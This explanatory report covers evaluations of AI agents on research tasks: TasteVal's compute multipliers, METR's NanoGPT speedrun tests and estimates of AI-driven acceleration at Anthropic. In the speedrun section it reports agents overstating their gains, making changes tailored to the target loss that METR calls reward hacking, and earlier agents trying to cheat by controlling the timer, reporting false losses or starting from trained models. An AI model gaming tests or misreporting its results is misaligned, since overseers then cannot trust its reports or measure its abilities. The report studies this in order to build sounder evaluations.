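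Agents gain from the same kind of selection. The MLE-bench paper reports that o1-preview won a medal in 16.9 per cent of its attempts, but won at least one medal in 34.1 per cent of competitions when it had eight attempts at each. A company could run a model several times and keep the submission with the best validation score, so comparing an agent's average with the best human understates what the company could get from the agent.

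The time-horizon study's treatment of failed attempts also favours people in one respect. Kwa and colleagues used only successful human attempts to estimate how long most tasks take, because contractors often gave up early to move on to better-paid tasks. If they had counted those failures, as they did for agents, the human time horizon would have been about 1.5 hours, even though people could spend up to eight hours on a task. Leaving out failures also makes long tasks look shorter than they are, which shortens agents' estimated time horizons.

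### Equal GPU time at unequal cost

A run of Opus 5.5 costs $282 and a human expert costs $9,123, so a company could run the model about 32 times on the same task for the price of one expert, or give it a much larger GPU budget. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that agents could do considerably better if they were given as much money as the experts cost. On the four tasks for which they plot scores against spending, Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the experts for less money, so those tasks have no expenditure horizon.

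The expert's higher cost matters less when experiments are expensive. A TasteVal attempt uses only about $100 of GPU time, so nearly all the cost of a human attempt is the expert's pay. If the GPU time cost $100,000 and the other costs stayed the same, the human attempt would cost only about 9 per cent more than the model's. A multiplier of 2.3, if it held at that scale, would save about $56,000 of GPU time, over six times the difference in the other costs.

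## Whether scores carry over to frontier work

No published study compares an agent with a team of specialists on the same frontier-scale project, so it is unknown whether a multiplier like Opus 5.5's would hold there. Researchers have instead made small tasks more realistic in one respect at a time, or compared task scores with a company's rate of progress.

### Withholding the score

Researchers at a frontier company usually have to build their own measure of progress, while TasteVal's agents normally see a validation score. Jaffe and Sherburn removed the validation set and validation scores from four tasks. They rewrote the instructions to mention a hidden score without explaining how the scoring program computed it. Two Claude models made six attempts at each task.

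| | Compute multiplier on the usual tasks (95% interval) | With the score withheld | Share of the multiplier kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 (0.64–1.85) | 0.54 (0.23–1.34) | 49% (19–104%) |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 (0.06–0.28) | 0.057 (0.021–0.16) | 40% (13–110%) |

Both intervals in the last column include 100 per cent, so neither drop is statistically significant. The true loss could be anything from none to more than four fifths.

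The human experts never attempted the altered tasks, so the 0.54 figure compares a model that couldn't see its score with experts who could. If the changes would also have halved the experts' efficiency, Opus 5.0 would still be about level with them, which is why Jaffe and Sherburn treat the figures as a lower bound. A fair comparison, with three experts attempting each of the four tasks at $9,123 an attempt, would cost about $110,000.

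In almost every run, the models built their own test to replace the missing one. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and scores on that part often predicted the hidden score poorly. That could happen in the published example, where the agent selects raw web pages in nine languages. If the training data is full of cookie notices, a model that predicts them well will do well on a sample of that data, but not on clean articles.

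Guessing what the task's author cares about thus seems to improve from one model to the next. But Jaffe and Sherburn took care not to hide so much that luck would decide the result. In a company, people may disagree about the goal itself, and then no public dataset would match it.

An unclear goal is one of 16 features of real work that METR counts to rate how messy a task is. Jaffe and Sherburn give the tasks in TasteVal an average of 7.5, compared with about 3.7 for those in METR's first time-horizon suite. This average should be treated with some caution because the people who wrote the tasks also rated them. The count also gives every feature the same weight, although Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that the features their tasks lack, such as real-time coordination with other agents, are among the most important in frontier research.

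### Code that experts have already improved

TasteVal's tasks are problems that nobody had worked on before, whereas a company's training code contains years of improvements. METR tested agents on code from the NanoGPT speedrun, which people had already improved through nearly two years of public competition. Six models started from the code that set the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000.

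METR compared the agents with people by estimating each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and human contributors would achieve the same speed-up. It put the human rate at a 1 per cent speed-up for every $2,500, based on about 16 hours of work at $150 an hour. An agent that reaches a speed-up of 1.2 per cent and then stops improving therefore has a horizon of $3,000.

The horizon differs from the amount the agent saves. If this agent needed $1,000 to reach 1.2 per cent, a company would save $2,000 by using it first and then switching to people.

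The agents overstated their progress in their own records because they kept the best of many noisy timings. METR ran every solution that claimed an improvement at least 40 more times. The gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, which gave both a horizon of zero. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5 per cent, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1 per cent. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have produced a 4 per cent speed-up.

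METR values all the human work on the speedrun at about $250,000. It concludes that agents working alone have not dramatically affected the speedrun's progress.

On TasteVal, Opus 4.8 matched the experts' final scores at a small fraction of their cost. In the speedrun, it fell behind people once the budget passed $3,300. The most likely reason is that contributors to the speedrun had already made the easy improvements, with agents partly responsible for a few of the earlier records. But the two tests also differ in hardware, scoring and type of problem, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

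#### How much the human cost matters

METR repeated the calculation with a lower and a higher human cost. Dividing each horizon by the assumed cost gives the speed-up at which the two curves cross:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8's horizon | Speed-up at the crossing | GPT-5.5's horizon | Speed-up at the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
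| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

If the assumed human cost is $2,500 or more, the agents make most of their improvements before people overtake them, so the horizon rises roughly in line with that cost. If it is $1,000, people overtake the agents almost immediately, and Opus 4.8's horizon is less than a twentieth of its main estimate. Opus 4.8's highest horizon, $14,400, is an extrapolation because it exceeds what the agent was allowed to spend.

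METR says the true cost of the human work could be much higher or lower. Two contributors estimated that six of their records averaged 24 hours each. But one of them also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, or 28 hours for each of his 18 records. Counting this time would roughly double the cost of his improvements and make the agents look better by comparison.

For the other records, METR had an AI model, Opus 4.6, estimate the hours from the code and the discussion around it. Its estimates only weakly matched the contributors' own. It estimated about seven hours for one change that had taken 40, probably because the final patch was small. METR multiplied all the estimates by 1.58 to correct for this, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.07 to 2.62. That interval alone would put the total cost of human effort between about $170,000 and $410,000.

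The two curves also include different costs. The agents' spending was mostly GPU time, while the human line includes only labour. METR expects more economical software to make the agents cheaper without changing their horizons much. The table supports this at the two higher human costs, since an agent that has already levelled off gains little from reaching the same point for less money. It doesn't hold at $1,000. If Opus 4.8's costs fell to a fifth of their current level, it would reach its 1.3 per cent for at most $660, and its horizon would rise from $120 to about $1,300.

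#### What the speedrun could use

METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the ten main changes made by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. He would accept seven, but he considered only three good optimisations and the other four less general. He liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the program that loads the training data, which GPT-5.5 found by timing each step. One of Opus 4.8's good changes gave more of the training steps to the final stage, which let the model being trained reach the target about 60 steps earlier.

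The maintainer rejected two of the larger gains as brittle. In one, Opus 4.8 kept the model training past the end of the schedule until it hit the target loss. In the other, GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. METR regards such changes as a special case of reward hacking, because they are tailored to the contest's target loss. They would be of little use to a company that wants the lowest possible loss.

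The acceptable changes account for about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's. Those changes alone give speed-ups of 0.9 and 0.5 per cent, which would take about $2,250 and $1,250 of human labour to achieve at METR's rate. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it less useful for other models than the usual human contribution. GPT-5.5, for example, produced about 650 variants, most of which changed the same few settings.

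#### Memory and newer models

Earlier runs show how easily knowledge of later records can spoil a test like this. METR first started some agents from a November 2024 record. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and then named a technique from a later record. GPT-5.5 made changes very similar to three later records without saying where they came from. METR discarded these runs as evidence. None of the models showed signs of knowing the records set after the March 2026 starting point, so their gains from there were probably real discoveries.

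In early versions of the task, agents tried to cheat by controlling the timer, reporting a false loss or starting with an already trained model. So METR moved the timer and the loss calculation into files agents can't edit, and now checks that the model is untrained before the clock starts.

The results are from July 2026. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came later. On TasteVal, Opus 5.5 used its compute about 2.7 times as efficiently as Opus 4.8. If Opus 5.5 only reached the same 1.5 per cent sooner, its horizon in the speedrun would hardly change. For a horizon of $10,000, it would have to find improvements worth 4 per cent. TasteVal can't show whether it would, because its tasks are new and still have easier improvements to find.

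The test also leaves out people who work with AI, which is how most AI research happens. METR expects that a person who uses an agent at the right times will do better than a person or an agent working alone, but its earlier experiments found that people can do worse with AI help. Agents that add little on their own could still speed up a researcher who picks the ideas and lets the agents do the tuning.

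### New ideas

The maintainer's complaint about fiddling with knobs raises the question of whether agents can come up with anything new. Jaffe and Sherburn note that some forecasts treat this as the key to self-sustaining progress in AI research, so they checked how original the work on TasteVal was. They took 30 official submissions from each of 18 models, drawn evenly from the least efficient, middling and most efficient third of each model's runs. An AI classifier, Fable 5.0, searched the literature for earlier versions of each method and put the submission into one of four classes:

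| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe, perhaps with different settings |
| Composed | Combines published components in a way that doesn't appear in the literature |
| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one published component |
| Invented | Contains at least one structural component that doesn't exist in the literature |

None of the 540 model submissions or the human submissions was invented. Even modified submissions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol, with at most one in 30 from each earlier model.

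The classifier found no inventions in 540 submissions from these models, so their true rate is probably below 0.6 per cent if the classifier was right. The human result is much less certain because there were only about two dozen runs. If experts invented something in one attempt out of ten, that many runs would still contain no inventions about 8 per cent of the time.

The classifier may also have mislabeled some submissions. Almost any new method resembles something already published, so the classifier needs a threshold for when a modified component counts as a new one. A stricter or looser threshold would move submissions between the last two classes, but it would do so for both people and models.

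The tasks give researchers little reason to invent new methods. METR's AI judge estimated that a speedrun improvement borrowed from existing work takes about two hours for each 1 per cent gain, and an invented one about eight times as long. It therefore makes sense to borrow first on a new problem, and a budget of 40 GPU-hours may run out while there are still ideas to borrow. This makes it hard to tell whether the models couldn't invent anything or didn't need to.

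Frontier researchers can't rely on borrowing known techniques for as long, and the speedrun's contributors also had to invent more as those techniques ran out. Opus 5.5's lead on TasteVal is good evidence that it can choose and combine known methods efficiently, but much weaker evidence of how it would do on a problem where those methods have already been tried. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if further gains require deeper ideas.

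### One company's rate of progress

Anthropic has both task scores and internal data on how fast its models improve. One of its tasks asks a model to speed up training code. According to *When AI builds itself*, the speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. The company says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside the companies.

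METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of such evidence. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

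The available measures differ widely:

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training-code task | 52-fold speed-up | One well-defined problem |
| Lines of code merged with Mythos Preview's help | 8 times as many | More code isn't necessarily more research |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity, October 2026 | About 12 times as high | Informal polls answered with little effort |
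| Growth of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | The index covers tasks that are easy to verify |

These numbers are compatible because they measure different things. A 52-fold speed-up means that one program runs in about a fiftieth of the time. The research itself may not have sped up that much, and Anthropic's own training code, which experts have already optimised, may not have as much room to improve.

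Even a real gain in productivity shrinks when it applies to only part of the work. If AI makes a share *f* of a company's research *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f* / *s*)

If AI makes half of the company's work 12 times as fast, the company as a whole becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8 times as fast. Making the same half 52 times as fast would raise this only to about 1.96, because the other half would take up almost all the time. The share of one half is invented, but the example shows how staff could be right about their own work while the company's progress only doubles.

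METR considers the staff estimates very weak evidence. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. A survey about Mythos Preview had only 18 respondents, four of whom thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its software. With so few answers, the true share among similar staff could be anywhere from 6 to 48 per cent.

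#### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Applying the same share to METR's full range gives 1.2 to 2.6 times.

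Whether the factor exceeds two matters because Anthropic stated in its public risk report in August that it didn't. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite: Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, but it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early warning threshold, though METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

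Published estimates have risen since then. According to thezvi, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's 1.9 is higher because it includes unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95 per cent interval as 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the 1.7. Without the unreleased models, thezvi notes, one could still argue that the rate jumped once with Mythos and did not change lastingly.

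Most of the help came from AI assisting human researchers. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. But in a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This fits the speedrun results, in which agents working alone added little. It also means the acceleration is only indirect evidence about tests like TasteVal, where a model works without a human researcher.

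#### Weaknesses of the comparison

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the evidence could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR's researchers also disagreed about parts of the assessment, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

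The comparison also depends on the earlier period. METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration. But the estimate could be too low for the coming year if AI takes over more of the research.

Another problem is that Anthropic's index is made of benchmark scores. If the company has become especially good at training models on problems that a program can grade, both the index and TasteVal will rise faster than the models' ability to do other work. METR's faster period begins in October 2025, and TasteVal's begins soon after, with the release of GPT-5.2 that December, but measures with the same bias can agree and both be wrong.

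Better evidence would come from records of how a company does its research. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how many researchers the company has, how they divide their time, how the company divides its compute, and how it splits its spending between computing and staff. If agents were taking over designing experiments, for example, researchers would report spending less time on it. Experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI would measure its effect more directly, but they take much more effort.

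Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share the most sensitive figures only with auditors or governments. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out that the evidence currently depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

### What forecasts assume

Forecasters have mostly relied on expert judgement to estimate how quickly AI gets better at research. Jaffe and Sherburn replace that judgement with TasteVal's trend in two existing models. They describe the results as naive extrapolations rather than forecasts.

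Both models relate research ability to general capability, so Jaffe and Sherburn first plotted the compute multiplier against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since GPT-5.2, the multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points on the index, compared with every 15.7 points before.

The first model is the AI Futures Model, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. It simulates how quickly AI progresses once AI systems write all the code, when much depends on how fast their choice of experiments improves. Kokotajlo's own settings assume a doubling about every 8 points. Replacing this with 4.6 changes the results of 10,000 simulations as follows:

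| | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Chance that better research taste alone makes each doubling of capability faster than the last | 51% | 88% |

Changing this one number thus moves the median by more than a year and a half. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, so TasteVal's data don't rule out Kokotajlo's original value of 8.

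The substitution requires only that an agent's ability grow at the same rate on TasteVal and in frontier research, not that the agent be equally good at both. The withheld-score experiment is a small test of this assumption. It showed no sign of slower growth on the messier tasks, but its intervals were too wide to rule out slower growth.

There is no similar test for scale. Jaffe and Sherburn think the ability to use parallel compute, as companies do, is probably growing faster than the ability they measured on one GPU, which would make their rate too slow. They also assume that skills TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve as fast as those it does. If the unmeasured skills improve more slowly, the forecast is too fast.

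The choice of measure also matters, because TasteVal's final scores have grown much more slowly than the compute multiplier. The multiplier is the natural choice for the forecasting models, which need a measure of how much more a given amount of compute can achieve with better research. But it doesn't show whether the agent can keep finding improvements after passing the experts' best result.

In the second model, from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, AI could keep speeding up its own development without more help from people only if each extra point on the capabilities index raised research effort by about 15.4 per cent. The paper uses reported productivity gains to estimate the actual increase at about 9 per cent, which is too little. It leaves research taste for later work.

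Jaffe and Sherburn add it. If the multiplier doubles every 4.6 points, each point raises the effective amount of experimental compute by

ln 2 / 4.6 ≈ 0.151,

or about 15 per cent. At the slow end of the interval, 8.8 points, it would be about 8 per cent. The contribution also has to be multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to experiments directed by AI. If that share is half, 15 per cent becomes 7.5.

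Under full automation, where AI directs every experiment and no money goes to human researchers, progress would sustain itself over most of the range that the model's authors consider plausible. If a third of spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only if better researchers make a large difference to results and experiments take no more than about 30 per cent of spending. METR found that Anthropic's acceleration still came mainly from AI helping people, so the company's research is not yet fully automated.
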